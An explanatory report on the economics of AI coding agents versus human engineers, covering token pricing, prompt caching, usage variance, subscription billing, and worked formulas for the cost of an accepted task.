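# The cost of AI-assisted software engineering compared with human engineers, and whether training costs count

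## The comparison and the decisions it serves

In AI-assisted software engineering, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes, tests and repairs code while human engineers direct and check it. Firms that work this way pay for both the engineers and the model, and managers have begun to compare the two costs, with conflicting results. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip company Nvidia, said in Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) that computing costs his team far more than its employees do. MPT Solutions' *An Engineer Costs $250K. Their Tokens Cost $20K* rejects a calculation now popular in boardrooms, which compares about $20,000 a year of model usage with a $250,000 engineer and makes the model look more than ten times cheaper.

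These claims are based on different comparisons. Catanzaro compared a deep-learning group's computing bill with its payroll, and Axios did not report what the computing was used for. The boardroom calculation compares the cost of generated code with the cost of an engineer, who does much more than write code. Both figures could be accurate, but neither would be enough to decide whether a particular firm should hire another engineer.

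### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is a language model joined to a program that can open and edit files and run commands on a computer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to one such agent, gives the example of an engineer who asks for a fix to some failing tests. The agent might run the project's tests to see which ones fail, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit the code and run the tests again. The engineer can interrupt at any point.

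*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, carries out such a sequence. The program around the model sends it the engineer's request and some standing instructions. Software first cuts this text into tokens, units that are often parts of words, and replaces each one with a number. The model then produces new tokens, one after another. Running a trained model this way is called inference. The output is either an answer for the engineer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it is a tool request, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. The loop stops when the model produces an answer.

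A repair can use a great many tokens because it can take dozens of rounds, and each round resends the text of the rounds before it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money* (2026) found that agentic coding tasks used on average about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and that input tokens (the text going into the model) drove the cost.

Model companies generally charge per million tokens, with a higher price for output than for input. The boardroom calculation assumes an engineer who uses 10 million tokens on a heavy day, four-fifths of them input. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the engineer's input costs $24 a day and the output $30. The total is $54 a day, or $13,500 over 250 working days. The same usage would cost $22,500 a year with the more expensive Claude Opus 4.8. The 10 million figure is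 MPT Solutions' guess at a heavy day, and the total changes in proportion to it.

Before anyone can use a model, a company has to train it. The company starts with a network whose millions or billions of numerical settings are close to random, runs enormous quantities of text through it, and adjusts the settings so that the network predicts the text better. Further training refines it for particular kinds of work, such as coding. After the company releases the model, an engineer's request uses these settings without changing them. The company therefore pays to train a given model once, however many people use it, but pays for inference with every request.

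In this report, training cost means the one-time cost of the computing that produces one model, including the final training run and later refinement. Development cost adds the one-time costs of experiments, failed runs, data and research staff. Model builders are firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI that train their own leading models. Model users, such as a bank or a games studio, buy access to those models and train none of their own.

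### Marginal, average, sunk and opportunity cost

Suppose a firm pays $2,000 a month in licences for a coding agent and a further $30 in tokens for every task.

- Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. The firm's next task costs it $30.
- Average cost is total cost divided by the number of units, including costs that do not vary with use. At 100 tasks a month, each task costs the firm $50.
- Sunk cost is money already spent that no present decision can recover. If the firm spent $40,000 last year connecting the agent to its code, that money is gone whether it keeps the agent or drops it.
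- Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of a resource. An engineer who spends Tuesday checking the agent's work is not spending Tuesday repairing the payment system.

A change of contract can change the marginal cost even if the technology stays the same. The research firm Gartner (2026), which forecasts that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028, describes vendors moving from a fixed fee per seat to charges based on consumption. Under consumption pricing the customer pays for every retry, whereas under a pure seat licence an extra task adds nothing to the customer's fees, though it still uses the vendor's computers.

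Marginal and average figures can also lead to opposite decisions, as shown in an experiment by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The experiment used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that a further 1% improvement takes a person around 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour (METR rounds this to $2,500). It then had AI agents work on the same problem and tracked what they achieved as spending increased.

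METR expects current agents to find the easy gains cheaply and then stall. It defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a human, given the same money, would have made equal progress, so their average costs are equal. The cheapest approach is to switch to the human before that, when the next dollar buys as much progress from the human as from the agent. Between that point and the horizon, the agent is still ahead on total progress, but each extra dollar would achieve more if spent on the human.

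METR estimated the horizons of the models it tested at between $0 and $3,000, based on six runs and a very rough estimate of the human side. The breakdown of the agents' costs may be more useful to anyone comparing costs, because token prices alone would have missed most of the spending. The experiments that agents ran on rented-grade hardware to test their ideas made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's set-up was probably wasteful.

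### Four decisions

A cost matters to a decision when the decision can change it. The table applies that test to four different choices.

| Who decides | The choice | Costs still avoidable | Costs already fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model user | Buy more AI usage or hire an engineer | Future tokens, the new engineer's full cost, extra review, extra bugs | Past set-up work, licences under contract, pay of staff who will stay either way |
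| A model builder | What to charge for a model | Computing that extra requests require | Servers under contract, development of the model on sale |
| An investor | Whether to fund the next model | The next model's development and the servers to run it | Money spent on earlier models |
| A society | Whether the technology is worth its resources | Chips, electricity and skilled work for future use | Data centres already standing |

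For a firm that uses a model, the human cost in the comparison is the fully loaded cost of an engineer, which is pay plus taxes, benefits, equipment and overheads. The firm avoids all of that cost only if it decides not to hire someone or lets someone go. If it buys an agent for engineers it plans to keep, it still pays their salaries, so the gain has to come from what they do with the time the agent saves.

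Some of those hours go into checking the agent's output. MPT Solutions estimates that an agent can cover 15% to 35% of an engineer's role, and that reviewing its output takes 0.3 to 0.5 of a senior engineer's time. For an engineer who costs $250,000, that is $37,500 to $87,500 of work saved against $75,000 to $125,000 of review. Taken literally, these figures mean review would cancel the whole saving over nearly all of the range, which seems inconsistent with the blog's conclusion that the productivity gain is real. The blog gives no data for either estimate, so the figures are best treated as a reminder to include review in the cost.

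*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work* (2025) found that people charged an average of $24.79 per task across several kinds of work, while an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39 and one running on GPT-4o cost $0.94. The ratio is at least ten to one, but it excludes the cost of checking the result. *GDPval* (2025), a test of professional tasks, calls a ratio "naive" if it leaves out quality and the time needed to put the work to use. Its expert graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of work from a model, or $86 of their time at median wages. The two studies used different tasks, so the $86 can't simply be added to the $2.39, but the figures show that a reviewer's time can cost many times as much as the tokens.

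*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents* (Herbold, 2026) was prompted by a remark from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that an engineer paid $500,000 should use at least $250,000 of tokens. Herbold simulated teams of developers and agents in 432 scenarios and searched for the cheapest team that could keep up with the work, counting developers' pay, the agents' tokens, and the damage from bugs that reach customers. Bug damage was the largest cost, and the best teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs. More capable agents were worth more than cheaper tokens because they made fewer mistakes for people to catch. Teams with highly capable agents usually cost less than all-human teams, while weak agents brought no consistent saving.

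These results come from a model of software development and depend on Herbold's estimates of how good agents are and how much a bug costs. Herbold's choice of which costs to count is still useful. The modeled teams pay for tokens, with no separate entry for the cost of developing the language model. Users of a language model bear that cost only to the extent that its developer recovers it through the price.

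Hiring is only one alternative to using agents. The newsletter essay *Can you know if coding agents are worth the cost* considers a job that agents can do for about a quarter of the $600,000 a small team would cost for a year, and points out that the firm may still be wrong to spend the money. It might buy something better with it, or a cheaper model might manage the job with more human guidance. In the essay's example, the cheaper model uses about $50,000 of tokens and adds ten days of salary.

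The builder's pricing decision depends on how full its servers are. Builders often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). When servers are idle, one more request costs little beyond electricity, because the builder has to pay for the machines anyway. When every server is busy, the request displaces another, and its cost is the value of that other use. Anthropic was in this second situation in April 2026, when demand exceeded its capacity and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages.

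Flat subscriptions complicate this, since the builder collects the same fee from light and heavy users. In *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee* (Rogelberg, 2026), Keith Lee, a professor of AI and finance, says that such fees do not cover the cost of serving heavy users. Even a builder that earns a little on every request might never recover what it spent on developing the model.

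An investor deciding whether to fund the next model can still avoid almost all of its costs, including the experiments, the training run, the researchers and the servers. The money spent on the last model is gone, though that model's record helps in estimating what the next one will cost and earn. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* examined the finances of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Each spent more on computing than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined, and their total expenses were two to three times their revenue. These totals combine the cost of serving today's customers with the cost of developing future models, and the investor needs separate figures for each. The investor also needs to estimate how much income the new model would add to what the old one would have gone on earning. The old model's income could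 shrink quickly if rivals release something better.

For a society, the real costs are the chips, electricity and skilled people, all of which could be used for something else. The token price is the wrong measure of these costs because part of it may be the builder's profit, which transfers money between firms without using up resources. Rogelberg cites a Morgan Stanley count showing that, by late April, big technology companies had announced $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, 69% more than in 2025. That total gives only a sense of scale, because it covers far more than coding and pays for buildings and machines that will be used for years.

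A firm that cuts a $250,000 engineering post saves $250,000, but society gains only if the engineer goes on to do something useful. Months spent looking for work are a loss that no firm records in its accounts. MPT Solutions adds that if firms stop hiring junior engineers because agents do junior work, there will be fewer senior engineers in five years to review what the agents write.

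## How model usage becomes a bill

The boardroom calculation of $54 a day assumed four input tokens for every output token, with all input charged at full price. Coding agents use tokens in very different proportions, and model companies charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, so bills can vary widely for the same number of tokens.

### One session, round by round

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money* traces a 31-round session in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a reported bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The model wrote a plan in round 1. In round 10 the agent read a test file and created a script to reproduce the bug, in round 17 it wrote another test script, and in round 23 it ran the project's tests. In round 28 it ran tests again and deleted its temporary files, and in round 31 it summarized the fix. Each round resends all the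 earlier ones, so the agent sent the plan from round 1 back to the model 30 times.

Suppose the first request in a session contains 20,000 tokens of standing instructions, tool descriptions and the engineer's words. Each round adds 2,000 tokens to the next request, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return 1,500. By round 30, the request is 78,000 tokens long. Over all 30 rounds, the model reads 1.47 million tokens and writes 15,000, a ratio of 98 to 1.

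In general, if the first request has *s* tokens and each round adds *g*, the total input over *n* rounds is:

*n* × *s* + *g* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of rounds. Doubling the session to 60 rounds doubles the output but more than triples the input, to 4.74 million tokens.

Output tokens are far fewer, but each one costs more. A model can process input tokens together, but it has to generate output one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each. Anthropic and OpenAI charge five times as much for output as for input on their current leading models. Output can also include reasoning that the model writes before it answers, which the engineer may never see.

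### The formula and current prices

To avoid repeating work on text that keeps coming back, model companies store the results of processing it for a while, a technique known as prompt caching. The customer pays slightly more than the normal input price the first time, when the company stores the results (a cache write). Each later request that starts with the same text pays only a small fraction of the input price for that part (a cache read). This gives the formula for a bill:

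bill = fresh input × input price + cache writes × write price + cache reads × read price + output × output price

Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* gave these list prices per million tokens in early December 2026:

| Model | Fresh input | Cache write | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 |
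| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $10 | $0.40 | $40 |

The write prices are for each company's shortest storage period, which is five minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI.

In the made-up session, the program caches the first 20,000 tokens and then 2,000 new ones in each of the next 29 rounds, for 78,000 tokens of cache writes. The remaining 1,392,000 input tokens are cache reads. The next table prices the session on Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model.

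| | Tokens | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache writes | 78,000 | $0.195 | $0.780 |
| Cache reads | 1,392,000 | $0.139 | $0.278 |
| Output | 15,000 | $0.150 | $0.600 |
| Total with caching | 1,485,000 | $0.48 | $1.66 |
| Total without caching | 1,485,000 | $3.09 | $12.36 |

The session also costs $0.48 on GPT-6.2 Sol, and it costs $1.94 on GPT-6.2 Astra. These totals assume that every model uses the same number of tokens, but in practice the number varies by model.

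Caching cuts the cost of this session by 84% on Sonnet 5.5 and 87% on Fable 5.2. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% in 500 agent sessions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The made-up session saves more partly because cache reads have become cheaper. On most Claude models they still cost a tenth of the input price, and at that rate caching would save 80% on Sonnet 5.5.

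Caching also narrows the price gap between models. Fable 5.2 costs four times as much as Sonnet 5.5 for fresh input and output but only twice as much for cache reads, so the session costs 3.4 times as much with Fable 5.2.

The discount is lost when the cache expires after five minutes. If the engineer takes a ten-minute break after round 30 and then asks a follow-up question, the model has to process about 80,000 tokens again. On Fable 5.2 this costs $0.80, nearly half as much as the whole session so far, whereas a cache read would have cost less than two cents. Anthropic will store the text for an hour instead, but writing it to the cache then costs twice the input price.

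The boardroom calculation depends on the mix of tokens as well as their number. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, 10 million tokens cost $36 if a fifth of them are output and there is no caching, but $3.26 if they are in the same proportions as in the made-up session. An annual estimate based only on a token count could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten even if the count is right.

### How much token use varies

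*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money* measures how much usage varies when agents repeat the same problems. It uses 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub, with tests that check each repair. Eight models each attempted every problem four times, for a total of 16,000 runs, all using the same agent program, OpenHands. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder.

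On average, the most expensive problem used about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest. Some of that difference is expected because some bugs are harder than others, but usage also varied when the same model repeated the same problem. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. A firm that budgets from a single run could easily misjudge its costs by a factor of two.

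Token use also varied by model. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The ranking stayed much the same on the 230 problems that all eight models solved, so the difference seems to come from how the models work rather than from which problems they can solve. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 opened and edited fewer files. For some of the costlier models, including Kimi-K2, around half of all file actions repeated an earlier action on the same file. Buyers therefore can't compare costs by list price alone, because a model with half the price per token costs the same if it uses twice as many tokens.

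Spending more on a problem barely improved the odds of solving it. Accuracy rose modestly between the cheapest run and the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the model also reread and re-edited the same files more often. A large bill is therefore poor evidence of thorough work. This doesn't prove that extra tokens are wasted, since a run that is going badly tends to be both longer and less successful.

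Human difficulty ratings predicted cost only roughly. Experts had estimated how long each repair would take a developer, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.32 with the agents' token use, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking. On about 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, the agents used more tokens than they did on the average problem rated at over an hour.

The study then had each model estimate its own usage before starting a task. The model could inspect the code and run existing tests, and it saw a worked example of an estimate. The best correlation between predicted and actual usage was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Every model underestimated its usage, especially for input. An estimate cost less than 6% as much as the task itself for GPT-5.2 and about a third as much for Sonnet 4.5, but Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on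 the estimate as on the task. The study suggests using such forecasts as a warning that a task may be expensive, which seems about as much as the results support. A hard spending cap is safer for a firm that needs certainty.

All eight models date from 2025 and newer ones may behave differently, so the spread is probably a better guide to the present than the ranking. The study's dollar figures for GPT-5, though not its token counts, may be too high, because its formula prices cached input at a fifth of the input price, while the listed price in the study is a tenth.

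### Why using fewer tokens can cost more

Since input makes up most of the tokens, an obvious way to save money is to send less of it. Several tools do this by shortening command output before the model reads it. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026), Weinberger and Hozez, who work at PointFive, tested three of these tools with Claude Code. They ran 103 tasks on seven code repositories using three Claude models, with each tool and with none, for a total of 2,908 runs, and compared what Anthropic charged.

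| Set-up | Command output removed | Change in bill |
|---|---|---|
| RTK, an open-source tool | 1.3% | −2.7% |
| RTK-ML, an experimental extension of RTK | 38.4% | +6.8% |
| Headroom, which rewrites requests on their way to the model | not measured | +48.4% |

The tool that removed over a third of the command output made the work more expensive. The agents completed 96% to 98% of the tasks in every group, so differences in success rate don't explain the result. RTK's small saving is less certain than the two increases because it wasn't statistically clear on the tasks the researchers held back for confirmation.

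The main reason is that command output made up only 3.3% of the cost, by Weinberger and Hozez's estimate, so removing 38.4% of it could save about 1.3%. Roughly 75% of the cost came from the standing instructions and tool descriptions that Claude Code sends with every request, which these tools can't shorten. Shortening the output also sometimes led the agents to search again for something the tool had removed or to run extra tests, and every extra round resent the whole conversation. The average run took 4.69 rounds with RTK-ML, against 4.46 without it.

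Those runs were much shorter than the 31-round Astropy session. Standing instructions make up most of the context in a short session, while a longer one gives a compression tool more to remove. But Weinberger and Hozez also ran 529 sessions of longer tasks on Claude Opus 4.8 and found no saving. RTK made no clear difference, an earlier experimental version raised costs by 6.5%, and Headroom raised them by 60.9%.

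The experiment also tested the bill formula, which came within about 1% of what Anthropic charged for a typical run. Across all runs, though, it left 8.7% of the spending unexplained. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the unexplained part grew at higher reasoning effort, which suggests that Anthropic billed for hidden reasoning that was missing from the reported output count. A firm that checks its invoices against its own token logs may find a similar gap.

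Cache writes and reads together made up about 80% of the bills, and output about 10%. Lower cache prices have since changed those proportions. If cache reads cost a tenth of the input price, as they did on the three models in the experiment, they would account for 45% of the made-up session's cost. They account for 29% at Sonnet 5.5's current prices and 17% at Fable 5.2's. Output is therefore a larger share of the cost than it used to be, and a tool that only trims old context can save less.

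Other methods have saved money. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed in *TokenEconomizer* that agents working on a series of tasks in the same environment repeatedly run into the same avoidable costs. Their program, which runs outside the agent and draws on earlier tasks, cut average token costs by 18% to 31% with comparable success when used with Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot. *FlowPlan* (2026) compared several techniques and found that some lost much of their saving to the extra work they created. One of them, AgentDiet, shortens the conversation by rewriting it, which takes additional model calls and cache writes. Total token use with AgentDiet ranged from 79% to 113% of what the agent used without it.

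### Subscriptions, seats and discounts

The calculations so far use list prices, which a customer pays when its software calls the model directly and the model company bills for usage. These prices vary with the service. Anthropic halves them for batches of requests that can wait, doubles them for a faster mode, and adds 10% to keep the processing in the United States. OpenAI takes 30% off a background request if the customer allows it up to two hours to finish, and 40% off if the customer allows up to eight. Tools can add charges. Both companies charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the tokens for what the search returns.

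Many engineers instead pay a fixed monthly subscription to use the model up to some limit. Anthropic's Max plan starts at $100 a month, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Max among the plans that include that model. According to Yotta Labs (2026), OpenAI's Pro, Business and Enterprise plans include GPT-6 Astra at no extra charge up to a weekly or monthly message cap. With a seat licence, a company pays a fixed fee for each employee who has access.

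A plan's fee can be far above or below the list price of the tokens an engineer uses. At list prices, $100 buys 60 of the made-up sessions on Fable 5.2. An engineer on a $100 plan who runs ten sessions a month therefore gets about $17 worth of usage. An engineer on the same plan who runs 20 sessions on each of 20 working days gets $663 worth, if the plan's limits allow it.

Vendors can offer such terms because light users help to pay for heavy ones, and the limits cap what the heaviest users can cost. List prices can also exceed the cost of serving a request, particularly when servers would otherwise be idle, so $663 of usage at list prices may cost the vendor less than that. There seems to be no published measurement of the average gap between fees and the list value of usage. Whether the fees and prices together cover the cost of developing models is a separate question.

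A firm on a subscription may greatly overstate what it pays if it values its tokens at list prices. If its vendor makes the switch to usage billing that Gartner describes, its costs can multiply even though its engineers work exactly as before.

El-Ramly (2026) argues in *ACEM* that this is why no fixed ratio between token and labour costs can hold. Token costs may be a negligible part of a project's cost when people supervise the agent closely and pay by subscription, but may approach or exceed labour costs when agents run on their own under usage billing. El-Ramly cites an Anthropic figure for ordinary use of Claude Code of about $13 per developer per active day. That would pay for 27 of the made-up sessions on Sonnet 5.5, or nearly eight on Fable 5.2.

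Large customers may pay less than list price even under usage billing. Anthropic mentions volume discounts and custom arrangements through its sales team. For customers who buy through Amazon's or Microsoft's marketplaces, it applies any negotiated discount before billing them. Outsiders therefore can't work out a large company's bill from its token use without knowing those terms.

### Why bills can rise as prices fall

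Token prices have fallen sharply. Anthropic charges $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, but only $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, a 73% reduction. A customer's bill still goes up if their usage grows to more than 3.75 times its previous level.

Usage can grow because a new model writes more for the same task. *Fable 5.1 vs Fable 5* (Bray, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's top model. Fable 5.1 charged 75% less than Fable 5 for cache reads and the same for input and output, so the same usage would have cost the same or less. But on a general test of model ability run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the cost per task rose 18%, from $3.14 to $3.69. Fable 5.1 produced 140 million output tokens on the test, compared with 83 million for Fable 5. In Bray's own small trial of 57 runs, Fable 5.1 wrote 12% to 37% more than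 Fable 5, depending on the effort setting.

The price change may have favored coding sessions more than those test tasks, because coding sessions rely heavily on the cache. The made-up session costs $3.12 at Fable 5's prices and $2.07 at Fable 5.1's. Even with 30% more output, it would cost less than $2.40 at Fable 5.1's prices. The same price change can therefore raise one customer's bill and lower another's.

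The size of a token can also change, because model companies sometimes replace the software that splits text into tokens. According to eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude models from version 4.7 onward split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens, a third less per token than Sonnet 4.6 at $3. But text that was a million tokens in Sonnet 4.6 is about 1.3 million in Sonnet 5.5, so the customer pays about $2.60 for it instead of $3, a saving of about 13%.

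Better models also lead customers to attempt larger tasks. A team that once gave an agent small repairs may now leave it to work on a large feature overnight, and a session's cost grows faster than its length. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports that attempts at SWE-Marathon, a test of long coding tasks, averaged 27.2 million tokens each, equal to 18 of the hypothetical sessions. Some agents also hand parts of a job to other agents, and Anthropic found in its own testing that Fable 5.2 could coordinate more than a thousand of them. If a thousand agents each ran a session on Fable 5.2 like the one in the table, a single request from an engineer would cost about $1,660.

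## What a finished piece of work costs with and without AI

A firm pays for the tokens an agent uses on every attempt, including attempts the firm discards. The firm wants an accepted task, meaning a piece of work that passes review and stays in the product. Producing one also takes engineers' time, so the comparison needs a price for an engineer's hour.

### What an engineer's hour costs

American software developers had a median pay of $133,080 in May 2024, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Employers also pay payroll taxes, insurance and retirement contributions. In the Bureau's surveys, benefits make up about 30% of what private firms spend on compensation. Roughly a quarter of the benefits spending is paid leave, which an annual salary already includes, so the other benefits add about 29% to the salary.

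| Yearly cost of one developer | |
|---|---|
| Pay | $133,100 |
| Taxes, insurance and retirement | $38,600 |
| Equipment, software, office and administration | $15,000 |
| Hiring and onboarding | $15,000 |
| Total | $201,700 |

The last two entries are assumptions. The hiring figure is $45,000 spread over three years, which is enough to cover a recruiter's fee of a fifth of the salary and about a month of lost work while the new engineer learns the code.

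A full-time employee is paid for 2,080 hours a year but works 1,840 after thirty days of holidays, vacation and sick leave, so each hour worked costs about $110. Dividing the annual cost by all 2,080 paid hours would give $97.

Other authors use very different rates. Herbold assumes fully loaded annual costs of $100,000, $150,000 and $250,000 for junior, mid-level and senior developers, or $48, $72 and $120 per paid hour. El-Ramly prices reviewers at $30 and $50 an hour, while METR valued its speedrun contributors at $150. Choosing $150 instead of $30 can therefore make the same human work look five times as expensive.

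### The salary behind Gartner's forecast

Gartner's forecast that AI coding costs will pass the average developer's salary by 2028 depends heavily on which salary is used for comparison. Gartner analyst Nitish Tyagi said in an interview, quoted in Slashdot's *Developer AI Token Costs Could Exceed Their Salaries in Two Years* (2026), that the forecast uses a global average of $2,000 a month.

Spending $2,000 a month on tokens for each developer comes to $24,000 a year, or 18% of median American pay. A US firm that spent this much would fulfil the forecast while adding only 12% to the $201,700 it already pays for each developer. Token spending would match median American pay at about $11,100 a month per developer.

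Tyagi acknowledged that the forecast doesn't apply to every salary, but had heard of a developer who used $20,000 of tokens in a month. Tyagi said the aim was "to alarm the industry" about what ungoverned token use could cost. Some firms have already exceeded Gartner's threshold. El-Ramly cites a Gartner survey in which about 6% of technology leaders reported spending more than $2,000 per developer per month.

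Gartner expects costs to rise, partly because light users will use AI more and vendors will raise prices to pay for their infrastructure and become profitable. So far, the first reason fits the evidence better, since Anthropic's price per token for its Opus models has fallen by almost three-quarters.

The forecast points to a difference between countries. A developer in a low-wage country pays about the same for tokens as one in California, but an hour of that developer's time costs far less. An agent that saves money in California may therefore not be worth using where wages are low.

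### The cost of an accepted task

The cost of getting one task accepted can be written as:

cost per accepted task = (tokens + human time × hourly cost) / acceptance rate + repair time × hourly cost

Tokens and human time are measured per attempt. Human time includes writing the specification and reviewing the result. Repair time is the average time engineers later spend fixing accepted work.

Suppose an attempt uses $15 of tokens and 0.75 hours of an engineer's time, and the engineer accepts 70% of attempts. Accepted tasks later need 0.2 hours of repair on average, perhaps because one in ten needs two hours. If the engineer's time costs $110 an hour, each attempt costs $97.50. Dividing by 0.7 gives $139 per accepted task, and repair adds $22, for a total of $161. If an engineer needs four hours to do the same task by hand, it costs $440.

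| What changes | Cost per accepted task |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $161 |
| Token price doubles | $183 |
| Repair time doubles | $183 |
| Human time per attempt doubles | $279 |
| Acceptance rate halves | $301 |

In this example, tokens could cost up to $210 per attempt, 14 times the assumed price, before using the agent became more expensive than the engineer working alone. The comparison is much more sensitive to the engineer's time. The agent would lose its cost advantage if specifying and reviewing its work took a little over two and a half hours per attempt.

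The agent saves less money when engineers earn less. At a salary of $2,000 a month, with the same proportional overheads, an hour of an engineer's time costs about $20. The agent's cost per accepted task falls to $47, but the cost of doing the task by hand falls by more, to $80. At this wage, the agent is cheaper only if tokens cost less than $38 per attempt.

Dividing by the acceptance rate assumes that the engineer repeats every failed attempt at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If 70% of attempts are accepted, then 30% of tasks need a second attempt, 9% need a third, and so on. The average number of attempts is 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + ... = 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

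But failures probably cluster in harder tasks. In the extreme case, the agent always succeeds on 70% of tasks and never succeeds on the other 30%. If the engineer tries the agent once on each task and does the failed ones by hand, the average cost is $245: $97.50 for the attempt, $132 for the manual work and $15 for repairs to the agent's work. If the engineer gives the agent three tries before taking over, the average rises to $303. That is still less than the $440 cost of doing a task by hand, but almost twice what the formula gives. A team can avoid some of this cost by giving up on a failing agent early.

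A retry can also cost more or less than the first attempt. The engineer has already written the specification, which saves time, but El-Ramly points out that a retry usually includes the rejected work and the reviewer's comments, so it uses more tokens.

The $440 manual cost is a little too low for a fair comparison with the agent, because people also review each other's code and make mistakes. Half an hour of a colleague's review and 0.1 hours of later repair would bring it to $506.

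Human time per attempt is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it may not stay constant as a firm uses more agents. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, reviews data on more than 10,000 developers in which a 98% rise in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a team accepts) coincided with a 91% rise in review time, while the organisations' delivery measures stayed flat. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a firm can't assume reviewers who handled ten changes a week will handle 20 as easily.

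El-Ramly also describes an experiment by Alaswad and colleagues in which 22 developers completed 110 real tasks using language models. The developers' effort depended more on checking and correcting the output than on the size of the task. A cost estimate based only on how much code a task requires could therefore miss most of the human work.

### A more detailed cost model

El-Ramly proposes the Agentic Cost Estimation Model (ACEM) to estimate costs before a project begins. It adds up the costs of tokens, human oversight, and infrastructure such as the computers that run the agent's tests.

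For tokens, the planner starts with a basic estimate for each step and multiplies it by two factors:

revision factor = 1 + rejection rate × retries per rejected output

context factor = 1 + α × (position of the step / number of steps)

The revision factor equals the result of the simpler formula above if every retry has the same chance of success. With 30% of outputs rejected and 1.43 retries needed per rejection, the factor is 1 + 0.3 × 1.43, which is also 1.43.

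The context factor accounts for the text that an agent resends, which grows as the job goes on. The factor rises linearly to 1 + α at the last step, where the team has to measure α. A value of α that fits short jobs will be too low for long ones. In the previous section's hypothetical session, a request grows to 3.9 times its original length after 30 rounds and 6.9 times after 60.

ACEM divides human oversight into review and rework. The planner assigns each type of task one of four levels of supervision, from checking each feature once to approving every action the agent takes. Rework is the rejection rate multiplied by the time a person spends correcting a rejected output. ACEM leaves out the cost of planning and specifying the work, so its estimates are too low for tasks that are hard to describe.

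El-Ramly prices two invented examples at Claude Sonnet 5 rates, excluding infrastructure costs. One is a form field that checks user input. The other is a complicated feature that spans several files and takes about 25 agent actions.

| | Form field | Complicated feature |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $0.38 | $35.48 |
| Review | $5.01 | $50.00 |
| Rework | $1.50 | $67.50 |
| Total | $6.89 | $152.98 |
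| Tokens' share of the total | 5.5% | 23% |
| Tokens' share at $110 an hour | 1.6% | 12% |

The last row applies the American hourly cost to El-Ramly's hours, which cuts the tokens' share by about 70% for the form field and by nearly half for the complicated feature. The token costs may also be too high. The estimate for the complicated feature has fewer than four input tokens per output token, all at full price, whereas real agent sessions mostly reread cached text at a steep discount.

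El-Ramly describes all these inputs as illustrative, and nobody has yet tested ACEM against real projects. Before using ACEM, a team would need to run a pilot with at least three tasks of each type and difficulty, recording tokens, rejections and review time separately. It could then convert its usual measures of project size, such as story points, into expected token use. The pilot would probably be useful even if the team never used the model, because it would measure the team's acceptance rate, which few firms seem to know.

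### When bugs reach customers

Both formulas base the cost of a bug on the time it takes to repair. A bug that shuts down a payment system costs far more than its repair, and Herbold's simulation of mixed teams shows how much that difference can matter.

To find the cheapest team, the simulation models a new project week by week for two years. Developers and agents build features as requests arrive, sometimes introducing bugs. Tests, code reviews and security audits catch some of the bugs, which people and agents then fix. At each release, any bugs that remain reach customers.

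Developers lose 2.5 hours a week for every agent they supervise, and more when an agent gets stuck or proposes a change to the software's overall design. For each scenario, Herbold's program tested 20,000 combinations of staffing, agents and release schedules, keeping the cheaper ones and varying them.

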